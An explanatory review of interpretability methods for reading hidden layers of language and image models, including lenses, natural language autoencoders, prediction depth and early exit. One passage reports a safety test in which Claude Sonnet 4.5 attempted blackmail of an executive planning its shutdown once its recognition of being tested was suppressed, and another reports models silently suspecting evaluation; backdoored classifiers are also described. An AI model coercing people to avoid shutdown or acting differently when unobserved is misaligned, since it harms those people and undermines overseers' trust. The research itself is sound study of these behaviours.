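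Sometimes information appears in the lens, but the model does not use the representation that the lens reads. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the passage's language and its choice of a famous author in that language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the swap.

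The lens space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states at any layer. Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed it on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own output.

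### Early, middle and late layers

The lens's readouts differ across three bands of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Up to a relative depth of about 0.38, they are mostly noise. From there to about 0.92, they tend to be words for concepts that persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to output.

These boundaries were found with the lens, so the early noise could be a fault of the lens. A small change in an early layer passes through many more layers, so an average over texts may describe its effects badly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the first boundary without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly between the two countries as the mixture changed. From a depth of about 0.38, it stayed close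 to one country and then jumped to the other. Something does change at that depth, but the experiment cannot rule out that earlier layers contain concepts in a form the lens misses.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to compare the Jacobian lens with the two older lenses. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They counted a concept as found if it was among a lens's top tokens at any layer, and combined the results across different numbers of top tokens. The tuned lens came last, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations, and larger for arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and multilingual prompts.

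For a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments at depths below 0.58. The tuned lens gave "red" from a depth of 0.38 onwards. It is trained to match the final output, so it gives the answer as soon as a hidden state contains clues to it. "Mars" appeared lower in its list at some layers.

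Nanda explains the difference by how the two methods approximate the later layers. The tuned lens is a kind of regression that learns what usually accompanies a hidden state at the end of the network. The Jacobian measures what a small change to that hidden state would cause. Suppose "bread" at a middle layer often goes with "butter" at the end, but only because attention brings in "butter" from another position. A regression would learn to read "bread" as "butter", but the Jacobian would not, because changing the amount of "bread" doesn't affect "butter".

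In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens largely by favouring tokens that are common in general. Almost all of the difference between the two lenses there came from the constant that the tuned lens adds at each layer, regardless of the input.

The ranking reverses when the test is how well each lens predicts the model's next word. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. This makes the Jacobian lens a poor choice for measuring how early a model's output becomes predictable.

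It is less clear which part of the Jacobian lens produces its advantage. Gurnee and colleagues report that several variants performed about equally well. Nanda concludes from the same tests, however, that versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly, and that most of the gain comes from including later positions. The basketball example fits Nanda's conclusion. The calculation can take little compute, since an average over only ten texts beat both older lenses.

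### Replications and failures

Nanda's review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model, using 25 texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

- Swapping concepts affected what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Instructions to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout.
- The layers formed four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than those in Claude.
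- The lens found the expected concepts in multilingual prompts and misspelled words.
- The tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. Either way, this result leaves open the explanation that the depth comparison ruled out in Claude. The best evidence that the lens finds real steps in a calculation still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

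The Jacobian lens may also work poorly on some models. In an informal test on two small versions of GPT-2, it predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of one and 22 of 23 layers of the other. This is unsurprising given its ranking on next-word prediction in Claude. But it was also worse at predicting words up to five places ahead, which it should be good at. The test did not cover intermediate concepts, though, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

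Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. In Qwen, the lens can show some whole phrases, because a single Chinese token can stand for one. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in the readout after ambiguous sentences, puns and lines of verse. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. They suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that the lens cannot show.

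Interventions on lens vectors are also hard to interpret when the model then writes a long text. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for such words and ran the test 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda points out that removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what it has written affects what it does next. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of no longer recognising the test.

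### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results using global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems working in parallel and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious, on this theory, when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity that all these systems can read. The researchers argue that the lens space has a similar function in a language model, because the model can report the space's contents, reason with them and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

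In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the theory's developers, find the parallel largely convincing but describe several differences. In people, a stimulus enters consciousness all at once, an effect called ignition. The first draft of the research had not tested for this, but the experiment with mixed countries, added later, showed a similar jump.

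Capacity also differed, since about 25 lens vectors can be active at once, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. However, many of these vectors stand for related words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of them at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. These counts are much closer to the human figure, though Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether the limits are alike.

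The most basic difference, in their view, is that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between regions, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers only once. They suggest that depth, or generating tokens repeatedly, might partly replace these loops.

In the same collection, the philosophers and cognitive scientists Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually accessible to the model, but think the evidence that they form a single system is inconclusive. For example, representations used for arithmetic and for creative writing could affect the output through different mechanisms. The lens would still group them because it selects directions by their effect on future words. This selection method also makes the lens vectors' strong connections to other parts of the network less surprising.

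All these comparisons are between a model and a theory of the brain. None of the experiments compared the readouts with measurements from people doing the same tasks, so they do not show that the bands of layers correspond to stages of human thought.

### Readouts that produce sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of tokens cannot. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe earlier methods for putting hidden states into sentences. The simplest inserts a hidden state into a prompt and asks the model to describe it. Another trains models called activation oracles to answer questions about hidden states, which requires labelled examples whose answers come from the original text. The question itself can also suggest a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues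 trained their own oracles, rewording the questions changed the scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction.

Their natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It consists of two models, both starting as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state.
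3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

If $h$ is the original hidden state, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average hidden state, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

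Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the mean squared error from guessing the average was 0.5 and the reconstructor's was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Without initial training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text. This gave a score of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The verbaliser's descriptions kept the style of the summaries, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

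A high score shows that a description contains information about the hidden state, but the two models might have developed a private code for that information that a human reader would not notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

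Editing a description can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", along with related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

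That edit could have worked just by making "mouse" more likely. In another test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, even though the edit did not name the kind of number to produce. This is better evidence that the description captured something about the model's reasons. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

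### False statements in the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often make false statements about the text the model has read. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstruction score rose. The score applies to the description as a whole, so a wrong chronicle barely lowers it if "Korean historical records" is enough to bring the reconstruction close to the original. The verbaliser, itself a language model, can also add plausible details that were never in the hidden state.

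Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some signs that help identify false statements. Statements about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking a single statement.

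Researchers can test these signs only on statements about the text, because they can check those against the original. They cannot directly check, for example, whether the model suspects it is being tested. Instead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect such a suspicion. Descriptions mentioned a test more often for safety and capability evaluations than for most real use, and usually less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested. These results support comparisons between conditions but do not show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one case.

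Evidence from outside the model can sometimes confirm a description. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They later found such examples.

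## When does a network settle on its answer, and can it lose a right one?

If a researcher applies the same kind of readout at every layer, the answers form a history of the forward pass. Suppose a classifier has six layers, the picture shows a cat, and the readouts give these answers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | cat | dog | cat | dog | dog | dog |

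The network's final answer, "dog", first appears at layer 2 but holds without interruption only from layer 4. Its prediction depth is therefore 4. With $\hat y_\ell$ for the answer at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y_L$ for the final answer,

$$\text{prediction depth} = \min\{\ell : \hat y_m = \hat y_L \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}.$$

This definition applies whether or not the network's final answer is correct. Some papers require a correct final answer, so this picture would have no prediction depth under their definitions. The readouts at layers 1 and 3 were correct, which raises the harder question of whether the network had the right answer and lost it.

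### Easy and hard pictures

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth. Its readout finds the 30 training pictures whose hidden states are closest to a given picture's at the same layer, and takes their most common category. The paper applied this to three kinds of image network and four datasets. Average prediction depth was lowest for pictures of clothing and highest for a collection with 100 categories of objects and animals. Largely the same pictures had a high prediction depth in networks trained from different random starting weights.

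To compare depth with difficulty, the researchers trained 250 copies of a network, each on a random 90% of the data, and tested each picture on the copies that had not trained on it. Nearly all copies gave the same answer for pictures with low depth, while answers for pictures with high depth depended more on the random starting weights and the choice of training pictures. Answers that settled in earlier layers were also more often correct, and the network had usually learned them earlier in training.

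However, a network can settle on a wrong answer at low depth. The networks consistently classified birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes from an early layer. Depth also depends on training. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss that does not reward a wide lead for the top category, the network grouped its training pictures by category only in the last layers.

### Common words and rare words

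Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, read four language models with the tuned lens. They recorded the first layer at which the token the model eventually output ranked first, which would be layer 2 in the table above. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers, words such as "the" reached first place at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The pattern was similar for the last time the token rose to first place.

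In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the later tokens were easier to predict. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. By the time the model predicts "City", the input already contains "New York".

In Pythia's first layer, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% in the final output. About 80% of these early predictions later changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and then refines them.

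But the lens itself may produce these guesses. When a hidden state contains little usable information, the tuned lens best matches the model's final probabilities by giving their average over all texts, which ranks the most common tokens highest. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that this lens favours common tokens in early layers. If it gives "the" by default, "the" will seem to settle early whenever it is also the final answer. Gupta and colleagues trained another lens with a thousandfold fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training bias a less likely explanation, but a lens without that bias would still default to common tokens.

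One of their experiments avoids the problem because it doesn't use a lens. They gave Pythia a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a question whose answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when the replacement was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. The hidden state at that position had therefore fixed the set of possible answers partway through the network. The tuned lens showed this change at about the same layers.

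### Do harder problems use more layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no evidence that harder predictions use more of a model's depth, although Gupta and colleagues argue that they do. They skipped one layer at a time, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much this changed the contributions of later layers at later positions in the text. They then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with larger effects. This average should rise with difficulty if harder problems need longer chains of calculation, but it stayed about the same across difficulty levels of competition mathematics and across factual questions with different numbers of steps.

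The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues measured when a token becomes readable, and their hard cases are tokens that are hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues measured how much layers affect later calculations, and their hard cases are problems with more steps. All the layers run for every token, so "the" can be readable at layer 5 while the other 27 layers compute as much as usual. For the same reason, a token that settles late takes no longer to produce than one that settles early, which complicates any comparison with human response times.

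Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly affected later positions, but affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The logit lens began to approach the final output about halfway through the network. They conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. With only 20 problems per difficulty level, they could have missed a small effect of difficulty. When they trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a problem did reach deeper layers, so a fixed depth is not inevitable in a transformer.

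### The runners-up

Once the top token has settled, later layers can still change the ranking below it. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, used the logit lens to follow the top five tokens through the largest GPT-2. The tokens tended to settle in order of rank, starting with the first. An image transformer showed the same order, and a speech recogniser showed it for the top three. A GPT-2 with random weights also showed it, for the top four.

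The researchers propose that the network works through a series of tasks, each fixing one place in the ranking. A linear classifier predicted from a hidden state which place came next, with 91% accuracy in the trained GPT-2 (chance was 20%) and 86% in the untrained one (chance was 33%).

But an untrained network has no task to work through, and the order may have a simpler explanation. In a large set of random scores, the gap between first and second place is on average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. As the residual stream grows, each new layer tends to change the scores by a smaller proportion, so first place would settle first because it has the widest gap below it, followed by second and then third. This would produce the same order without any switching between tasks.

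Lioubashevski and colleagues also took a hidden state in which a word had already settled and copied it into another position, where the same word would have settled at a later layer. The word then usually settled at once. They take this as evidence of a switch, but the later layers were continuing from a state in which the word was already ahead.

How early a token settles is some evidence of whether it is right. When GPT-2's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was still changing at the last layer.

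### Overthinking in image classifiers

Stopping early would be more useful if later layers sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, called this the destructive effect of "overthinking". They attached six internal classifiers to each of four image networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. For up to about half of the images a network got wrong, at least one internal classifier had given the right answer.

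This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there were six chances to be right. If six classifiers guessed independently among ten categories, at least one would be right

$$1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$$

of the time. Two of the three datasets had more categories, and with the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, guessing would succeed only 3% of the time. But even when one of the six is right, a user doesn't know which one to believe.

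It is more useful to ask whether any internal classifier is more accurate overall than the network's final output. The table gives the results for Tiny ImageNet, where the best internal classifier was always the sixth, close to the end.

| Network | Original accuracy | Best internal classifier, network frozen | Best internal classifier, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% | 63.1% |
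| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

In three of the four frozen networks, the original output was more accurate than the intermediate classifiers, so the late layers corrected more answers than they spoiled. In the fourth, the best of six classifiers beat the original output by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Joint training gave higher accuracy than the original network every time, but it changed the whole network, so this doesn't show that the original's last layers reduced its accuracy.

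Kaya and colleagues give a better example, using networks with a backdoor. An attacker trains such a network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a particular trigger. Early exits raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 12% to 84%. The early layers did support the right answer and the later ones replaced it with the wrong one, but only because someone had trained the network to get these pictures wrong.

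Baldock and colleagues report an even larger gain. For 100 pictures, a readout at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%. They chose these pictures as the most extreme cases in which the network settles late when the picture is new to it but early when the picture is in its training set. When the network settles early on a training picture, even its early layers usually group that picture with others of its labelled category. Choosing such pictures nearly guarantees that an early readout will succeed, so the result is weak evidence about other pictures.

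### False examples in a prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied language models that had learned a task, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative, from examples in the prompt. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, for instance with the two labels swapped. They used the logit lens to read every layer of 11 models, correcting for each layer's overall bias towards particular labels.

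In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the labels in the prompt were true or false. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset, and accuracy with false labels then declined. The table shows the average results over 14 datasets when the researchers set the late layers' contributions to zero.

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | True labels, full model | True labels, late layers removed |
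|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's improvement with false labels is clearly more than noise. In that model, removing only the late attention heads worked as well as removing the whole layers (47.6%), while removing only the late feed-forward blocks had almost no effect (38.0%).

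Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 38.9%, with almost no effect on accuracy when the labels were true. Because the rest of the model still ran and produced the answers, this is good evidence that a few late components were overriding information that favoured the right label.

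Whether the model made a mistake depends partly on how we define a mistake. A prompt that consistently swaps two labels could be read as an instruction to swap them, and a model that does so has learned the pattern in the examples.

### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about ordinary questions in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave 12 small models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. Most models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

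Linear probes did much better. The researchers trained separate probes for each letter and tested them on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two models. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the right count from the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. This gap widened sharply at the end of the network, where the last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that components in the last layers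 then suppress it.

The evidence doesn't fully support either half of this conclusion. The probes' 80% is not comparable with the models' 33%, because the probes had a different set of options. Each probe chose between zero and every higher count for which there were 1,000 words. For a rare letter, the only options could be zero and one, so guessing would be right half the time.

The probes may also have done the counting themselves. If a hidden state contains a word's spelling, a probe can learn to compute the count from it. Testing on new words rules out memorising whole words, but not this. One could check by asking the model about one letter and probing for the count of another. If the probe did equally well on both letters, the hidden state would contain the word's spelling rather than a count made in response to the question.

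The measure of suppression can also increase when the right answer is becoming more probable. Suppose the right count is 2 and the model answers "1". If the lens gives both a probability of 0.02 just before the last layer, and the final probabilities are 0.5 for "1" and 0.2 for "2", the gap grows from 0 to 0.3 even though the probability of "2" has risen tenfold. For wrong answers, the gap has to end above zero, because the model's answer is the token with the highest probability. To show that a model lost the right count, the researchers would need to find an earlier layer where the right count was the most probable answer.

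Qwen's late layers seem to favour "1" whatever the word, which would help whenever the right count is 1. This looks more like a default answer than a mechanism for suppressing correct ones. Activation patching provides some better evidence of suppression. When the researchers copied the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a prompt with the right count into a prompt with a different count, the model's preference for the right count fell. But they did not remove this head and check whether the model counted better.

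### Middle layers and unstated facts

According to a summary by Csordás and colleagues, *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states from the middle of language models often work better than the final ones as input for other tasks. This fits with Csordás and colleagues' own finding that the second half of the network concentrates on predicting the next token. A researcher who wants to sort reviews by topic, for example, has good reason to try a middle layer. But a better result from that layer would not show that the later layers had lost a right answer, because the model had not given an answer about the topic.

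*Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) concerns facts that language models encode in their hidden states but don't output, which is closer to losing an answer. But finding such a fact requires a readout other than the model's own output, so we again have to ask how much that readout contributed. The fact may also remain in the last hidden state, in which case the later layers didn't remove it.

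### How to tell whether an answer was overwritten

When an earlier layer scores higher than the last one, the later layers may have overwritten a right answer, the readout added to the earlier layer may have produced the improvement, or the researcher may have picked the best layer after seeing the scores. The last explanation is the easiest to rule out, by choosing the layer on some of the data and scoring it on the rest.

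Researchers can check the readout by fitting the same kind of readout to the last layer. If it is equally accurate there, the later layers haven't destroyed the information, but the unembedding fails to turn it into the right answer. An untrained network or a control task can show how much of the score comes from the readout's own training. But even if the readout is less accurate at the last layer, the network may never have been using the information at the earlier layer to form an answer.

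Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give an example of how a readable answer can mislead. They trained a small transformer to do calculations such as 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, followed by 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Before answering, the model took six extra steps, producing vectors instead of words. The logit lens could read the intermediate result, here 13, at all six steps.

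The researchers then changed the second number in the input and restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it just before the first of the six steps could bring back every right answer. Restoring it at the first step brought back about 80%, and restoring it at the second step in the earlier layers brought back about 70%. Restoring it at any later step brought back none, even though the intermediate result was still readable there. Some of the later copies of that result may have served as backups. When the researchers let the model use only one of these positions, it still got most answers right if that position was any of the first four steps.

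Testing for overwriting therefore requires an intervention. The researcher identifies the suspected late component on one set of inputs, removes it on another, and scores the network's own answers. If the component was overwriting right answers, removing it should restore them without making the network wrong on inputs it previously got right. Removing random components of the same size should not restore them. The experiment with five attention heads comes closest to this test, which the letter-counting study has not yet included.

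### Does early exit improve accuracy?

On ordinary inputs, early exit mostly saves computation. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) made models 1.7 to 2.1 times faster on a range of language and image tasks, with less than a 2% loss in performance. Kaya and colleagues cut average computation by more than half on two datasets and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet while preserving accuracy.

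A network that stops when it is confident can stop at a wrong answer, because early layers are sometimes confidently wrong. Bajpai and Hanawal therefore trained another network to estimate how reliable the confidence is, and adjusted the stopping threshold while the system was in use.

There is a theoretical reason to expect early exits to work well when researchers train them together with the network. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, proved that in such a network with residual connections, the number of exits with a training loss above $\varepsilon$ is at most

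$$\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\rho} + \beta + \delta\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of each early exit in training, and $\delta$ is how far training ended from the best possible result. The proof assumes that some network could reach a loss of at most $\beta\rho^k$ after $k$ blocks of layers. With $\beta = 2$, $\rho = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, at most 12 exits can have a loss above 0.5, whether the network has 20 blocks or 200. The theorem applies only to training data, and it limits the number of poor exits but not their positions in the network.

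Some studies report that stopping early makes a model more accurate. *AD-EE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain, from tests of models that identify objects in pictures taken from cars. Stopping early reduced the delay by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 44%. The researchers chose the stopping layer on one set of pictures and tested it on another, which guards against picking a layer that did well only by chance. But they chose a separate layer for each kind of object. In one model it was layer 14 for vehicles and layer 17 for people, so using the method in a car would require identifying the kind of object before choosing where to stop. Testing one kind of object at a time is also a problem, because a layer that answered "person" for every picture would get a perfect score on pictures of people. A fairer test would mix all the pictures together, use the same stopping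 rule for all of them, and compare the accuracy with that of the full model.

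## Do intermediate layers match people's judgements of images better than the final layer?

Sometimes they do. In a 2016 experiment on spotting animals, people's choices agreed best with classifiers fitted to intermediate layers, although those fitted to later layers were more accurate. Studies with other tasks and other ways of measuring agreement found the best match closer to the end of the network.

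### Animals seen for 50 milliseconds

In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) showed black-and-white photographs to people recruited online. Each photograph appeared for 50 milliseconds, and participants had 500 milliseconds to press one key for an animal or another for anything else. Half of the 1,800 photographs in the main experiment showed animals, and the rest showed artificial objects or natural scenes. The 204 participants were right in 77.4% of trials, excluding the 13.7% in which they missed the deadline.

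The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to each layer of three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19), using 80,000 photographs. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth and reached 95% at the highest layer of VGG16.

To compare the layers with people, they gave every photograph two scores. The human score was the share of participants who classified it correctly. The layer's score was the distance of the hidden state $h$ from the classifier's boundary,

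$$s = \frac{y\,(w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constant, and $y$ is 1 for animals and −1 for everything else. The score is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores peaked at intermediate layers and began to fall about 70% of the way through all three networks. In VGG16, the peak came after about ten of the 16 layers. Eberhardt and colleagues show the layers' correlations only as curves, but they report a correlation of 0.74 between groups of participants. They drew these groups repeatedly from the same pool, so two separate groups would probably agree somewhat less.

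They suggest that people who categorise images quickly rely on features of intermediate complexity. If haste were the reason, people with more time might agree better with deeper layers. A control experiment with 77 other participants extended the response deadline from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 74% to 84%, but agreement rose only slightly, and by about as much for intermediate layers as for late ones. The short deadline therefore doesn't seem to explain why agreement peaked at intermediate layers. The photographs still appeared only briefly, so the experiment did not test normal viewing.

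### How a more accurate layer can be less like people

A layer can get more pictures right while finding different ones difficult. Suppose two layers give these scores to four pictures of animals:

| Picture | People who were right | Middle layer's score | Late layer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat facing the camera | 95% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Dog on a lawn | 85% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Frog among leaves | 60% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
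| Snake in grass | 40% | −0.5 | 1.9 |

The middle layer gets the snake wrong, so its accuracy is 75%, but it ranks the pictures exactly as people do and its rank correlation with them is 1. The late layer gets all four right, but it is most confident about the snake and least confident about the cat. The cat and the snake are each three ranks away from their place in the human order, so the correlation is

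$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(3^2 + 0 + 0 + 3^2)}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = -0.8.$$

In the real disagreements between people and the highest layer of VGG16, the layer typically did better on snakes, worms, camouflaged animals and objects in unusual settings. People did better on typical pictures, such as a cat looking straight at the camera.

### Objects from many angles

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, found that the highest layers were the most human-like. Their 26 participants sorted computer-generated pictures into planes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships. The objects varied in size, position and rotation across seven levels, from none to a great deal. Each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds. A blank screen followed for another 25 milliseconds, then a pattern of noise meant to stop feedback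 from higher visual areas of the brain.

The researchers fitted linear classifiers to the layers of several networks and compared them with people in two ways. One comparison measured whether the classifiers and people confused the same categories. It excluded correct answers and rescaled the errors so that overall accuracy didn't affect the comparison. For images with plain backgrounds, classifiers fitted to the highest layers generally made the most human-like errors.

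The other comparison, representational similarity analysis, needs no classifier. For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated the dissimilarity between the two hidden states as one minus their correlation. They did the same for people, using the proportion of participants who chose each of the five categories. They then correlated each layer's dissimilarities with the human ones. This correlation also tended to be highest at the top layers, though it was only about 0.2 even for the most human-like networks.

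On natural backgrounds, accuracy and similarity to people again didn't rise and fall together, but the pattern was different. In a 19-layer network, accuracy peaked at layer 16, the last convolutional layer, and then fell in the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from the whole layer before. Similarity to people was highest at layers 16 to 18, even though layers 17 and 18 were less accurate than layer 16. Extra depth helped mainly when the viewpoint varied a lot. When it didn't vary at all, most of the networks were most accurate at layer 2.

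### Ratings of similarity

People's ratings allow finer distinctions than their choices between categories. In *The challenge of representation learning*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023) tested the layers of 26 image networks against ratings of how similar two photographs look, how similar the things named by two words look, and how typical a photograph is of its label. They also used two sets of response times. The photograph similarity ratings came from 480 people and covered 3,000 pairs.

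The researchers fitted no classifier. They measured the similarity of two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their hidden states,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert},$$

and represented each word by the average hidden state of 100 to 200 photographs with that label. The table gives the rank correlations with people's ratings for three of the best layers.

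| Layer | Two photographs | Two named things | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, a late convolutional layer | 0.774 | 0.666 | 0.361 |
| VGG-M-1024, fully connected layer 7 of 8 | 0.741 | 0.660 | 0.389 |
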